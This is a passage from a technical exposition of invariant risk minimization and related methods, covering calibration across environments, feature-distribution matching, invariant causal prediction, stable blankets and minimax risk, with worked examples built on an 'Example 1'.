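and now both sides can change together. For the extra predictor, both are about 0.698 in the first training environment and 0.665 in the second. Huh and Baidya consider it a fundamental flaw of the method that invariance arises only through a shared right side. The flaw does no harm while w is unrestricted, but practical versions restrict w.

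### Equal means and equal distributions

Equal conditional expectations do not imply equal conditional distributions. In Example 1, Y given X1 is Gaussian with mean X1 and variance s, so the two training environments have the same conditional expectation but different conditional variances. The probability that Y exceeds X1 by more than 5 is about 6% when s = 10 and 13% when s = 20. The rule Y = X1 is still the best point prediction from X1, but an error margin estimated in the first environment would be too narrow in the second.

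Arjovsky and colleagues chose the weaker condition deliberately, because noise levels vary in real problems and do not affect the optimal prediction rule. The earlier method of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen requires the regression errors to have the same distribution in every environment. On Example 1 it would reject every choice of inputs:

- X1 alone, because the error variance is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other
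- X2 alone and both inputs together, because the coefficients change
- no inputs at all, because the variance of Y is 20 in one environment and 40 in the other.

When Y has only two values, its mean determines its distribution, so the two conditions coincide.

Patel uses kernels to put both conditions in one framework. A kernel k(y, y′) measures the similarity of two target values. Each value y is represented by the function k(y, ·), and a distribution by the average of these functions. Patel calls a set of inputs invariant if the average for Y given those inputs is the same in every environment. With a Gaussian kernel, different distributions always have different averages, so invariance means equal conditional distributions, as long as the inputs have the same support in all environments. With the linear kernel k(y, y′) = yy′, the average is E[Y]·y′, which depends only on the mean, so the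 condition becomes the one in invariant risk minimization. (Patel otherwise assumes bounded kernels, and the linear kernel is bounded only if Y is.) Other kernels give conditions between these two. For instance, (1 + yy′)² retains the means of Y and Y², which is enough to reject X1 in Example 1.

Patel also proves that whether Φ is invariant depends only on which inputs it distinguishes, so relabelling the features one-to-one doesn't affect invariance. This answers the objection that the constraint is empty because w can always be absorbed into Φ. But merging feature values can create or destroy invariance. In the example of cows and camels, dropping colour and keeping only shape creates it. Merging the two shapes as well would destroy it if the proportion of cows differed between the countries.

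Patel's proof concerns full conditional distributions, but the same reasoning applies to conditional expectations. It no longer applies when the classifier w must be linear. For example, the representations x and (x, x²) retain the same information, but if Y = X², a linear classifier can predict Y only from the second.

### Calibration in every environment

A predictor of probabilities is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives probability α, the outcome occurs with frequency α. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, require this in each environment separately:

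E_e[Y | f(X) = α] = α for every environment e and every α that f outputs there.

They give the example of a classifier that assigns a 0.9 probability of illness to a group of patients. In one hospital, 85% of these patients are ill, and in another 95% are. If both hospitals have the same number of these patients, the classifier is calibrated on the pooled data, and only checking calibration in each hospital separately reveals the instability.

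If w is unrestricted and the loss is of the kind discussed above, the feasible predictors are exactly those that are calibrated in every training environment. If w is optimal on Φ in an environment, then w(Φ(X)) is the expectation of Y given the features there, and averaging this expectation over all feature values for which w outputs α gives α. Conversely, if f is calibrated in every environment, we can use f as the representation and the identity function as w. Calibration means that the expectation of Y given f(X) is f(X), so this w is optimal in every environment.

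Agreement between environments is a slightly weaker property than calibration in every environment. If a classifier gives a group of patients a 0.9 probability of illness, and 80% of them are ill in both hospitals, the environments agree but the classifier is overconfident. Wald and colleagues prove that such a predictor f can always be recalibrated. Let g(α) be the shared frequency of illness among cases with output α. Then g ∘ f is calibrated in every environment, and its mean squared error is never higher than that of f, because g(α) is the best prediction for those cases. In the example, g replaces 0.9 with 0.8 and lowers the mean squared error for these patients by 0.01.

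Huh and Baidya make the same distinction by counting equations. Agreement among m environments gives m − 1 equations. Requiring the predictor to be optimal in each environment adds an mth equation, which sets the shared value equal to the predictor's output.

A predictor that is calibrated in several environments is also calibrated in every mixture of them, because an average of frequencies that all equal α is also α. Calibration does not guarantee accuracy. For example, a predictor that always outputs the overall frequency of illness in a single environment is calibrated there.

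This reading is useful because we can measure calibration directly, by sorting predictions into bins and comparing the average prediction in each bin with the observed frequency. This check also detects the extra predictor in the two-bit example, because its outputs differ from the average of Y in both training environments. Wald and colleagues report that training for calibration in every environment finds the right predictor in this problem. Training or adjusting models this way also improved results in new environments on four data sets from WILDS, a benchmark for performance under changed conditions.

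For numerical targets, the theoretical analysis also requires the model to predict the average of Y² correctly in every environment. The rule Y = X1 in Example 1 cannot meet this requirement, because the average of Y² given X1 is X1² + s, and s differs between environments.

*Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) builds on multicalibration, a criterion from algorithmic fairness research that requires calibration within many groups of cases. The paper lets the groups depend on the target as well as the input, which extends the approach to problems where the relation between X and Y changes. The best predictor from all inputs, E[Y | X], is always multicalibrated for groups based on inputs alone, but not necessarily for groups that also depend on the target.

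### Matching the distribution of the features

Requiring the features Φ(X) to have the same distribution in every environment would rule out X1 in Example 1. This condition constrains Φ(X) alone, and it can conflict with accurate prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of two environments that differ only in how common the classes are, with Y = 1 in half of the cases in the first and nine-tenths in the second.

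A classifier that is perfect in the first environment outputs 1 half of the time. If its features have the same distribution in the second environment, it also outputs 1 half of the time there. At most 50% of all cases can then be correct outputs of 1. At most 10% can be correct outputs of 0, because only 10% of cases have Y = 0. The accuracy is therefore at most

0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6.

The paper gives 20% and concludes that the result is worse than random guessing, but the correct bound does not imply this. Accuracy cannot fall below 40%, because even if the classifier outputs 1 for every case with Y = 0, it also outputs 1 for the other 40% of cases, where 1 is correct. The objection to matching still holds, since a perfect classifier trained on the first environment without matching would remain perfect in the second.

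*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves the general bound for groups of people. If a classifier outputs 1 equally often in two groups, its error rates in the two groups add up to at least the difference between their frequencies of Y = 1. This is because, within each group, the frequency of the output 1 and the frequency of Y = 1 can differ by at most the error rate. In the example the difference is 0.4, so a classifier with no errors in the first environment has an error rate of at least 40% in the second. A classifier that outputs 1 in 70% of cases has an error rate of at least 20% in each.

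*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves a similar bound for every method that matches feature distributions. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that matching features while minimizing error in the first environment is fundamentally flawed when class proportions differ between the two environments.

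A natural remedy is to match the distribution of Φ given Y across environments. If Y also has the same distribution in all environments, then so does the pair (Φ, Y), and the expectations of Y given Φ agree. Kamath and colleagues note that the risk is then also equal in all environments, which equal expectations alone do not ensure. But if the distribution of Y changes, Φ can have matching distributions given Y without equal expectations of Y given Φ, or the reverse.

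The table shows two cases in which a feature Φ and a target Y are each 0 or 1. In the first case, someone assigns Y based on Φ with 10% errors, and Φ = 1 becomes more common. In the second, Φ is a measurement of Y with 10% errors, and Y = 1 becomes more common. Each cell gives the value in the first environment, then the second.

| What changes, from 0.5 to 0.9 | Frequency of Φ = 1 | Φ = 1 among cases with Y = 1 | Y = 1 among cases with Φ = 1 |
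|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of Φ = 1 | 0.50, 0.90 | 0.90, 0.99 | 0.90, 0.90 |
| Frequency of Y = 1 | 0.50, 0.82 | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.90, 0.99 |

Invariant risk minimization keeps the feature in the first case and excludes it in the second, while matching within classes does the reverse. The second case resembles a medical test that stays equally reliable while the disease spreads. The feature is useful there, but one fixed classifier cannot give the right probabilities in both environments. Zhao and Gordon cite a theorem showing that this conflict is general. When class frequencies differ between the two groups, no binary classifier that makes errors can satisfy both conditions. Arjovsky and colleagues generalize the first case to discrete inputs with noisy labels. They argue that, for almost every pair of input distributions, matching within classes rules out every nonzero representation that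 elicits an invariant predictor.

In Example 1, the input X2 given Y is Gaussian with mean Y and variance 1 in both training environments. The input X1 given Y has mean Y/2 in both, but its variance is 5 in one environment and 10 in the other. Matching the features given Y would therefore keep X2 and reject X1, which is the wrong choice.

Huh and Baidya propose a weaker form of this condition as a replacement for invariant risk minimization. They require only the mean of the predictor's output given Y to be the same in every environment. The linear version requires E_e[f(X)Y] to be the same in every environment, which compares environments directly and avoids a right side that changes between them. They prove that this condition removes unstable features in a linear setting with enough environments, if the distribution of Y stays the same. In Example 1 that distribution changes, and a rule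 aX1 + bX2 has E_e[f(X)Y] = (a + 2b)s. This is equal for s = 10 and s = 20 only if a = −2b, and the null predictor has the lowest risk among such rules.

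## Why causal mechanisms give invariant predictions, and what else is invariant

If the average of Y given some features is the same in two training environments, it could still be different in a third. Arjovsky and colleagues expect the agreement to hold more widely because they attribute it to causation. In their account, the process that produces Y from its direct causes works the same way whatever happens to the other variables, so direct causes give invariant predictions. Inferring causes from invariance is much less reliable, because other sets of variables can also give invariant predictions.

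### Autonomous mechanisms

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* links the invariance of causal mechanisms to what the economist Trygve Haavelmo called autonomy in 1944 and what the computer scientist Judea Pearl calls modularity. Structural equations are autonomous if replacing one leaves the others unchanged. The philosopher James Woodward based his account of causation on a similar idea, that a relation is causal only if it would still hold under some interventions on the cause.

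Example 1 shows how a causal relation differs from other regularities in this respect. Let v₁, v and v₂ be the variances of the noise in X1, Y and X2. The regression of Y on X2 has the coefficient

(v₁ + v)/(v₁ + v + v₂),

which depends on all three assignments, so an intervention on any of them can change it. The regression of Y on X1 has the coefficient 1 for all values of the variances, because it depends only on the assignment of Y.

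Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) applied this asymmetry to machine learning in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*. They assume that the mechanism that turns a cause into its effect contains no information about how the cause is distributed, so a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in the other. Their example is gene splicing, whose basic mechanism may be stable across species even though the genomes differ. The assumption usually fails in the direction from effect to cause, because the distribution of the cause given the effect depends on both the mechanism and the distribution of the cause.

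Causal prediction means predicting an effect from its cause, and anticausal prediction means predicting a cause from its effect. In causal prediction, a change in the distribution of the input X does not change the distribution of the target Y given X. In anticausal prediction, a change in how common each value of Y is does change the distribution of Y given X. For example, as a disease spreads, a positive result on an equally reliable test becomes more likely to mean that the patient has the disease. Unlabeled inputs improve the estimate of the distribution of X, which has no information about Y given X if X is the cause but can help if X is the effect.

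### Valid interventions and the mean of Y

Besides excluding loops and unlimited noise in Y, Definition 7 in the paper by Arjovsky and colleagues requires a valid intervention e to preserve the mean of Y given its causal parents, Pa(Y):

E_e[Y | Pa(Y)] = E[Y | Pa(Y)],

where the right side refers to the model before the intervention. In any two environments, the expectation of Y given its parents equals the same function from the original model, so the two expectations are equal. As a definition, this comes close to assuming the conclusion. The structural equation explains why so many interventions meet the condition.

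Suppose that Y ← f(Pa(Y), N), where the noise N is independent of all the other noise terms. Because the graph has no loops, the parents are computed without using Y or N, so N is independent of them. Therefore

E_e[Y | Pa(Y) = p] = E[f(p, N)].

The right side contains only the function f, the value p and the distribution of N. An intervention on any other variable can change how often the parents take the value p, but not the average of Y when they do.

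Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen did not allow any intervention on Y. Definition 7 allows the variance of the noise in Y to change, as it does in Example 1, provided the average of Y given its parents stays the same. Additive noise with mean zero meets this condition, because if Y ← g(Pa(Y)) + N, the average of Y given Pa(Y) = p is g(p) for every variance of N. But if Y ← (X1 + N)², the average of Y given X1 = x is x² plus the variance of N, so changing that variance is not a valid intervention.

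The derivation also needs the parents to be independent of the noise in Y, which fails if a hidden variable H affects both the parents and Y. Let X ← H + noise of variance v and Y ← X + H, where H has mean zero and variance 1. The best coefficient for predicting Y from X is then 1 + 1/(1 + v), which is 1.5 in an environment with v = 1 and 1.25 in one with v = 3. The causal coefficient, 1, is optimal in neither, so the constraint of invariant risk minimization rules it out. For such cases, *Causal inference using invariant prediction* proposes requiring instead that Y − γX have the same distribution in every environment, whether or not γ minimizes the error. Ordinary regression cannot find such a γ, which makes the search much harder.

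### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen used invariance to look for causes. If the direct causes of Y give an invariant regression, a search through all sets of variables for invariant regressions should have the set of direct causes among its results. Their method, invariant causal prediction, assumes that Y is a linear function of some set S* of the measured variables plus noise. The noise must be independent of the variables in S* and have the same distribution in every environment. The direct causes form such a set if no intervention acts on Y and no hidden variable interferes.

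The procedure has three steps:

1. For every subset of the variables, including the empty set, test whether the regression of Y on that subset has the same coefficients and the same distribution of errors in all environments. The test has a chosen error level α, such as 5%.
2. Keep every subset that the test does not reject.
3. Report the variables that belong to all of the subsets kept.

One version of the test fits a single regression to the pooled data. It then compares the errors in each environment with those in the others, using a t-test for the means and an F-test for the variances.

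A variant of Example 1 illustrates the procedure. The noise in Y and X2 now always has variance 1, while the variance of X1 is 1 in the first environment and 4 in the second. With unlimited data, the regressions are as follows.

| Variables | Coefficients | Error variance | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 2, then 5 | no |
| X1 | 1 in both | 1 in both | yes |
| X2 | 2/3, then 5/6 | 2/3, then 5/6 | no |
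| X1 and X2 | 1/2 and 1/2 in both | 1/2 in both | yes |

The procedure keeps {X1} and {X1, X2} and reports X1, the only direct cause.

With probability at least 1 − α, every variable the method reports belongs to S*. This coverage guarantee holds because the method reports only the variables common to all the sets that the test does not reject. If the test does not reject S*, these variables must all belong to it, and the test wrongly rejects S* with probability at most α. Mistakes about other sets cannot break the guarantee, so the analyst doesn't have to correct for the large number of subsets tested. The analyst also doesn't have to know which variables the interventions acted on.

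The guarantee doesn't cover how many causes the method finds. With a single environment, every regression is trivially invariant, so the empty set passes and the method reports no causes. Madaleno, Sand and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bayesian Hierarchical Invariant Prediction* that the same happens when several environments differ too little. They also criticize the amount of computation, since d variables have 2^d subsets to test, more than a million for 20 variables.

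With enough interventions, the method finds all the causes. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* proves this for linear Gaussian models if, for each variable other than Y, some environment fixes that variable alone at a value different from its usual mean. This condition is often stricter than necessary. If one parent of Y depends directly on all the other parents, a single intervention on that parent is enough for almost all values of the model's parameters.

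### From subsets and tests to a learned representation

Invariant risk minimization kept the link between causes and invariance but changed the procedure. It replaced subsets of variables with a learned representation Φ, which reduces to a subset when Φ copies some coordinates and drops the rest. It also compared conditional means instead of distributions of errors.

The third change, from tests to optimization, affects what the method looks for. Invariant causal prediction reports the variables common to all invariant sets, while the 2019 objective selects the invariant predictor with the lowest summed risk. In the variant of Example 1, the summed risk is 2 for X1 alone and 1 for X1 and X2 together, so the objective uses both variables, even though X2 is an effect of Y. The objective also has no counterpart to the error level α. Arjovsky and colleagues see an advantage in avoiding thresholds,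 because data that are only approximately invariant should still lead to an approximately invariant solution. This applies to the penalized version but not to the exact problem, which tiny perturbations can reduce to the null predictor.

Experiments have given conflicting results on how well invariant risk minimization and invariant causal prediction find causes. Arjovsky and colleagues simulated ten causes and ten effects of a target in three environments, in some cases with a hidden common cause or with the inputs mixed together. Their gradient-penalty version of invariant risk minimization estimated the weights of the causes more accurately than pooled training or invariant causal prediction, which rejected most of the true causes. Patel simulated 1,000 variables, of which four were direct causes. With a sample size of 2,000, invariant causal prediction found half of the causes on average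 and reported no false ones. A linear gradient-penalty model selected four variables in each of eight runs, and none was a cause. Patel's task is far harder because it has so many candidates, and the gradient-penalty version was not designed to select variables.

In *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-Environment Data*, Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026) state that invariant risk minimization does not generally recover the causal parents, even in linear models. They add that this method and several later ones may select non-causal variables if the environments differ too little. The variant of Example 1 is such a case, even with unlimited data, because neither environment intervenes on X2.

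### Adding variables that Y does not affect

A descendant of Y is a variable that Y affects, directly or through other variables. All other variables are non-descendants, including the parents of Y, the causes of those parents, and unrelated variables. The set of Y's parents always stays invariant when non-descendants are added to it.

To prove this, let R be any group of non-descendants and write Y ← f(Pa(Y), N) as before. The parents and the variables in R are all computed without using N, so N is jointly independent of them. Given Pa(Y) = p and R = r, Y therefore has the distribution of f(p, N), which does not depend on r. If no intervention acts on Y, this distribution is the same in every environment, so the enlarged set is invariant. If only the variance of additive noise changes, the same argument shows that the conditional mean is invariant.

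With unlimited data, these additions do not make prediction worse, because the best prediction from Pa(Y) and R is the same as the best prediction from Pa(Y) alone. But an invariant set may therefore contain variables that do not cause Y. Patel checked this on eight random models with eight variables each. The test accepted the set of parents every time and between 92% and 100% of the sets that added one non-descendant.

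Patel also proved exactly which sets are invariant under two conditions on the environments. Both concern the distribution of Y given a set of variables, and no environment may intervene on Y:

- Parent activation: for every set that lacks at least one parent of Y, this distribution differs between some pair of environments.
- Descendant activation: for every set that contains a descendant of Y, this distribution differs between some pair of environments.

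Under these conditions, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain all the parents of Y and no descendants. The parents are therefore the smallest invariant set and the only variables common to all invariant sets. The conditions nearly restate this conclusion, since they require every other set not to be invariant. They are useful because they show which kind of wrong set can also be invariant when the environments are not diverse enough.

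Without parent activation, a set that lacks a parent can be invariant. This can happen through cancellation, as in an example from *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. Let Y ← X2 + X3 + noise and X3 ← −X2 + noise, where X2 and the noise in X3 have the same distribution. The two effects of X2 on Y cancel, so Y keeps the same distribution if an intervention sets either X2 or X3 to zero. The empty set is then invariant, although Y has two parents.

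Parent activation can also fail without any cancellation. Suppose that G affects X1, X1 affects Y, and the environments differ only in the distribution of G. The distribution of the parent X1 then changes too, but the distribution of Y given G stays the same, so {G} is invariant. Since {X1} is also invariant and shares no variable with {G}, invariant causal prediction returns the empty set.

Patel weakened this condition in the simulation with 1,000 variables and measured the overlap between the reported variables and the true causes on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.41 when the condition held, 0.15 when it held weakly, and 0.03 when it failed. When it failed, the method that reports only common variables returned almost nothing, which is safer than returning wrong variables.

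Without descendant activation, a set that contains an effect of Y can be invariant, as {X1, X2} is in the variant of Example 1. That set would no longer be invariant if we added a third environment in which the noise in X2 has variance 4, because the best coefficients on X1 and X2 there are 4/5 and 1/5 instead of 1/2 and 1/2.

More sets of variables count as invariant if we compare only the conditional mean of Y, not its full distribution. Suppose Y ← X1 + X2 + noise, where X2 is independent of X1 and has mean zero and a variance that changes across environments. The mean of Y given X1 is then X1 in every environment, but the distribution of Y given X1 changes. Using both parents still gives a better value of the invariant risk minimization objective, because it lowers the risk. A method that selects the smallest set with an invariant mean would leave out X2.

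### The stable blanket

An effect of Y can improve predictions, and it does so reliably as long as nothing interferes with how Y produces it. Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, introduced the stable blanket to make use of such effects. Kühne and colleagues define it through the children of Y, which are the variables that Y affects directly. The forbidden descendants are the children on which some intervention acts, together with everything that those children affect. The stable blanket consists of

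- the parents of Y
- the children of Y that are not forbidden
- the other parents of those children.

Knowing the values of a child variable's other parents helps to interpret the child. For example, if a thermometer's reading depends on both room temperature and sunlight, knowing the amount of sunlight makes the reading more informative about the room temperature.

The stable blanket is invariant for the following reason, provided that all the relevant variables are measured. Set the forbidden descendants aside. None of the remaining variables is computed from a forbidden one, since it would then be forbidden too. The joint density of the remaining variables is therefore a product with one factor for each variable given its parents. Only the factor of Y and the factors of its permitted children contain Y. The density of Y given all the other remaining variables is thus proportional to

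p(Y | parents of Y) × the product of p(C | parents of C) over the permitted children C.

No intervention acts on Y or on these children, so the expression is the same in every environment. Besides Y, the expression contains only the variables in the stable blanket.

The same expression shows that, once the stable blanket is known, the other permitted variables add no information about Y. The mean of Y given the stable blanket therefore has the lowest risk in each environment among predictors that avoid forbidden descendants. Kühne and colleagues prove this result, which implies that the stable blanket is never worse than the parents alone. In the variant of Example 1, the stable blanket contains both variables and halves the error variance, from 1 to 1/2. This advantage can disappear if someone later intervenes on X2. If the variance of the noise in X2 rises to v₂, the rule that weights both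 variables by 1/2 has an error variance of (1 + v₂)/4, which is higher than that of X1 alone when v₂ is above 3.

The argument fails if the noise in Y changes, because p(Y | parents of Y) then differs between environments. This happens in the original Example 1, where neither training environment intervenes on X2, but the changing variance of Y alters the best weights on X1 and X2, so {X1, X2} is not invariant. Allowing the noise in Y to vary therefore also helps to exclude effects of Y that no environment intervenes on.

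For prediction from measured variables, Pfister and colleagues posed almost the same problem as invariant risk minimization. They minimize the pooled squared error over functions that equal the mean of Y given some subset of variables in every environment. This is the 2019 objective with Φ restricted to selecting variables and w unrestricted. In practice, they average the regressions on many subsets, giving the most weight to those that are both stable and accurate. They applied the method to protein measurements from mice on low-fat and high-fat diets to look for genes related to a gene known to be involved in cholesterol production. Many of the genes the method selected belonged to the same pathway or a neighbouring one.

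Kühne and colleagues tested the idea on a physical device in which a lamp shines on several light sensors. The target was derived from an infrared sensor at the first position, and an adversary could interfere with the sensors at the third. Using data from three environments and no causal graph, their method selected the lamp's colour settings and the two sensors at the second position as predictors. The lamp affects the target, but these two sensors presumably do not. Kühne and colleagues suspect the sensors and the target share a hidden cause, such as background light. Adding the two sensors to the lamp settings lowered the error under the reference conditions.

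### Are image labels causes or effects?

For images, the direction of causation is unclear. Schölkopf and colleagues regard handwritten digit recognition as anticausal because the label causes the pixels. A person intends to write a 7, and that intention produces the movements that produce the image.

In the dialogue at the end of the 2019 paper, one of the two characters argues instead that the pixels cause the label in most labelled data sets, because people look at a picture and write down what they see. Several people often label the same picture, which makes the label almost deterministic. If labellers work the same way everywhere, the distribution of the label given the whole image is the same in every environment.

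Both positions fit one chain, from the writer's intention to the image and from the image to the annotation. They differ over whether Y is the intention or the annotation, which depends on how the labels were made. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of an X-ray labeled with the result of a biopsy on the same patient. Nobody derives that label from the X-ray, whereas a radiologist's reading of the X-ray would be an annotation.

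The annotation view removes much of the need for invariant risk minimization. If the label depends only on the image and people label in the same way everywhere, then Φ(x) = x is feasible with unrestricted functions. It also has the lowest possible risk in every environment, so pooled training has the same solution. The dialogue includes this point as a possible explanation for why pooled training works so well on annotated data.

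On this view, a network that fails on cows at the beach fails for other reasons, such as having seen too few such pictures or having too little capacity. Schölkopf and colleagues similarly point out that, in causal prediction generally, a rule learned from limited data may have to change even if the distribution of Y given X never does, because learning favours simple functions that fit well where the training inputs are common. Comparing environments might still help, but that does not follow from the causal argument for invariance.

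Arjovsky and colleagues tested their method on Colored MNIST, a data set in which they chose the causal direction. They gave digits from 0 to 4 one label and digits from 5 to 9 the other, then reversed a random quarter of the labels. They coloured each digit red or green according to its final label, but made the colour disagree with the label in 20% of cases in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment. Shape is therefore a cause of the label, and colour is an effect of it. In the test environment, pooled training reached 17.1% accuracy, the gradient-penalty version of their method 66.9%, and a model that saw only grey digits 73.0%. The experiment shows that the method can reject an unstable effect of the label, but it does not represent ordinary annotation, in which the colour is already in the picture before anyone labels it.

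Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyse a model in which the label comes first. The label y is 1 with probability η and −1 otherwise. It generates two groups of latent features, which are not observed directly:

z_c = yμ_c + Gaussian noise with variance σ_c² in each coordinate

z_e = yμ_e + Gaussian noise with variance σ_e² in each coordinate.

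The input x is a function of both groups of features, which could in principle be recovered from it. The parameters η, μ_c and σ_c² are the same in every environment, so z_c contains the invariant features. Because μ_e and σ_e² vary across environments, z_e contains the environmental features, whose relation to the label changes.

Both groups of features, z_c and z_e, are effects of y, and y has no causes in the model. A predictor restricted to causal parents could therefore only output a constant. The useful invariant predictor relies on z_c, the stable blanket, which is a group of y's children that no intervention in this model acts on. Definition 7 would allow interventions on z_c, because valid interventions may act on any variable other than Y. Rosenfeld and colleagues obtain a useful invariant predictor by allowing changes only in z_e.

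Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that causation could equally run from z_c to y. Dividing the two Gaussian densities and taking the logarithm gives

ln[P(y = 1 | z_c)/P(y = −1 | z_c)] = 2μ_cᵀz_c/σ_c² + ln[η/(1 − η)].

This is a logistic regression with fixed coefficients, which could equally describe a mechanism that produces the label from the features. As long as η stays constant, we cannot tell from data on z_c and y whether the features cause the label or the label causes the features.

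Whether the label generates the feature or the feature generates the label matters when the labels become more or less common. Let z_c be a single feature with μ_c = σ_c = 1. If the label generates the feature and η, the probability that y = 1, rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the probability that y = 1 given z_c = 0 also rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so z_c is no longer invariant. If the feature generates the label, larger values of z_c may become more common and make y = 1 more frequent, but the probability given z_c = 0 stays at 0.5. Whether an invariance found in training will hold after a change in class frequencies therefore depends on the causal direction, which the training data may not reveal.

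### What "causal" can mean for learned features

Arjovsky and colleagues treat invariance as the main feature of causation and are willing to do without a causal graph. Their example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which holds across experiments although it is hard to say which quantity causes which. For images, they doubt that one pixel causes another. They expect causal relations to hold between the objects photographed, and regard invariant correlations in the images as a proxy for those relations.

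On this reading, calling a representation causal means that its relation to the target stays the same under a stated set of interventions. The claim depends on that set, since the relation of X1 and X2 together to Y is invariant until some environment intervenes on X2. The claim also applies to the whole representation, not to single features. Patel notes that the relation between Y and one of its parents can vary when the other parents are left out. An invertible map can also mix the features of a learned representation without changing any prediction.

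Invariance does not establish the stronger claim that changing the feature changes the target. In the cows and camels example, the feature is the animal's shape. Retouching a photograph so that the cow looks like a camel would change the label if the label is an annotation of the photograph, but not if it records which animal stood in front of the camera. The same representation and classifier could fit the training data equally well in both cases.

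## Whether the invariant predictor has the lowest worst-case risk

Invariant risk minimization aims for a low worst-case risk, but its constraint asks only for invariance. Arjovsky and colleagues connect the two with a claim about all environments, meaning all those that valid interventions can produce. According to the claim, which they state without a proof, the following properties of a predictor are equivalent:

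- It is invariant across all environments.
- It has the lowest possible worst-case risk.
- It uses only the causal parents of Y, and outputs the mean of Y given those parents.

### What is left of the claim

If w is linear without an intercept, the null predictor is a counterexample because it is invariant in every environment but ignores the parents of Y. Its worst-case risk in Example 1 is infinite, because an intervention can set X1 to any value and the mean of Y changes with it. Nonlinear representations provide more counterexamples. One is the rule that outputs X1 when X1 is positive and zero otherwise. It is also invariant, with the same multiplier optimal in every environment, because its output equals the mean of Y wherever that output is not zero. Its worst-case risk is also infinite.

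If w may be any function and the loss is squared error, a predictor is invariant exactly when it predicts m(p), the mean of Y when Y's parents have the values p. For every input x, a valid intervention can hold all the inputs at x without changing how Y is assigned. The features are constant in that environment, so the only optimal prediction is m(p), where p is the parents' values in x. A classifier that is optimal in all environments must therefore output m(p) at every x. Conversely, m is invariant because valid interventions preserve the mean of Y given its parents.

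The same environments show that m has the lowest worst-case risk. When an intervention holds the inputs at x, every predictor's risk is at least the variance of Y given p. The risk of m in any environment is an average of such variances, so it cannot exceed the largest of them.

A predictor can have the lowest worst-case risk without being invariant. Suppose Y and its only parent are each 0 or 1. The probability that Y = 1 is 0.5 when the parent is 0 and 0.9 when it is 1. The invariant predictor outputs these probabilities and has a worst-case squared error of 0.25, which occurs when the parent is always 0. A predictor that outputs 0.5 and 0.7 has an error of 0.25 when the parent is 0 and 0.13 when it is 1, so its worst case is also 0.25.

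A weaker form of the claim therefore holds. If w is unrestricted and interventions can set every input, the mean of Y given its parents is the only invariant predictor, and no other predictor has a lower worst-case risk.

### The minimax argument

The link between causes and worst-case risk is older than invariant risk minimization. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) describes the causal coefficients of a linear model as the solution to a worst-case problem, and suggests this view could avoid some of the difficulties of searching for causal graphs. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015) proved a general result that doesn't require a causal graph or interventions that hold inputs constant.

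Let X_S be a set of variables given which Y has the same distribution in all training environments, and let X_T be the remaining variables. The set of all environments contains every distribution with that same distribution of Y given X_S, apart from a technical condition on densities. Within this set, X_T may depend on X_S and Y in any way. The theorem states that the conditional expectation g(u) = E[Y | X_S = u] has the lowest worst-case squared error of all predictors, including those that use X_T. (The main version is for linear predictors, and an appendix covers nonlinear ones.)

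The proof compares two environments:

1. Take any predictor f and any environment A.
2. Construct an environment B that has the same joint distribution of X_S and Y as A, but in which X_T is drawn independently of both. B belongs to the set because the distribution of Y given X_S has not changed.
3. Fix a value t of X_T. The predictor f(·, t) is then a function of X_S alone, and X_T carries no information about Y in B, so the error of f(·, t) is at least that of g.
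4. Averaging over t gives R_B(f) ≥ R_B(g). Since g uses only X_S, its risk is the same in both environments, so R_B(f) ≥ R_A(g).

So for every environment A, there is an environment B in which the risk of f is at least as high as the risk of g in A. The worst-case risk of f therefore cannot be lower than that of g.

In Example 1, X_S is X1 and X_T is X2. Suppose s = 10 and B replaces X2 with an independent draw of the same variance, 21. The pooled rule, with coefficients 1/16 and 15/16, then has a risk of about 37.2, while the rule Y = X1 still has a risk of 10.

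The comparison uses only the conditional mean of Y, so it also works when the noise in Y varies, as in Example 1. But it requires the set of all environments to contain a matching B for every environment A, which no training data can confirm. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues call it a strong and untestable assumption that the invariance holds in the test environment, and they believe nothing nontrivial can be proved about unseen environments without an assumption of this type.

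They also give a case in which the invariant predictor is better on average. Suppose Y depends linearly on X_S, and a further variable is Z ← cY + noise. Each environment draws its own c independently from a distribution with mean zero and variance τ². If a rule gives Z the coefficient b, its risk averaged over new environments is

(mean squared error of the part that uses X_S) + b²(τ²E[Y²] + variance of the noise in Z).

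Because c averages zero, there is no term linear in b, so b = 0 is best. Pooled training gives Z a nonzero coefficient whenever the values of c in the training environments do not cancel. If c has a nonzero mean, Z is useful on average, and the invariant predictor is better only when c varies enough between environments.

The theorem does not determine which invariant set to use. As Kühne and colleagues point out, each invariant set S has its own set of environments, those that preserve the distribution of Y given X_S. In the variant of Example 1 in which only the variance of X1 changes, both {X1} and {X1, X2} are invariant in training. The regression on X1 is optimal if X2 may come to depend on Y in any way, whereas the regression on both is optimal if the distribution of Y given both never changes. Kühne and colleagues extended the theorem to binary classification and to all losses for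 which the mean is the unique best prediction, but the extension has the same limitation.

### Example 1 without interventions on X2

Suppose that the noise parameter s in Example 1 can take any value up to 20, but the assignment X2 ← Y + noise is the same in every environment. The error of the rule Y = X2 is then just the noise in X2, so its risk is always 1. The invariant rule Y = X1 has risk s, so its worst-case risk is 20.

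The rule Y = X2 is not invariant, and it is not quite the best rule either. The risk of aX1 + bX2 is again

s[(1 − a − b)² + (1 − b)²] + b²,

which never decreases as s grows, so the worst case is s = 20. The regression for that environment, with coefficients 1/21 and 20/21, has the lowest worst-case risk, about 0.95. This is the rule that robust learning finds.

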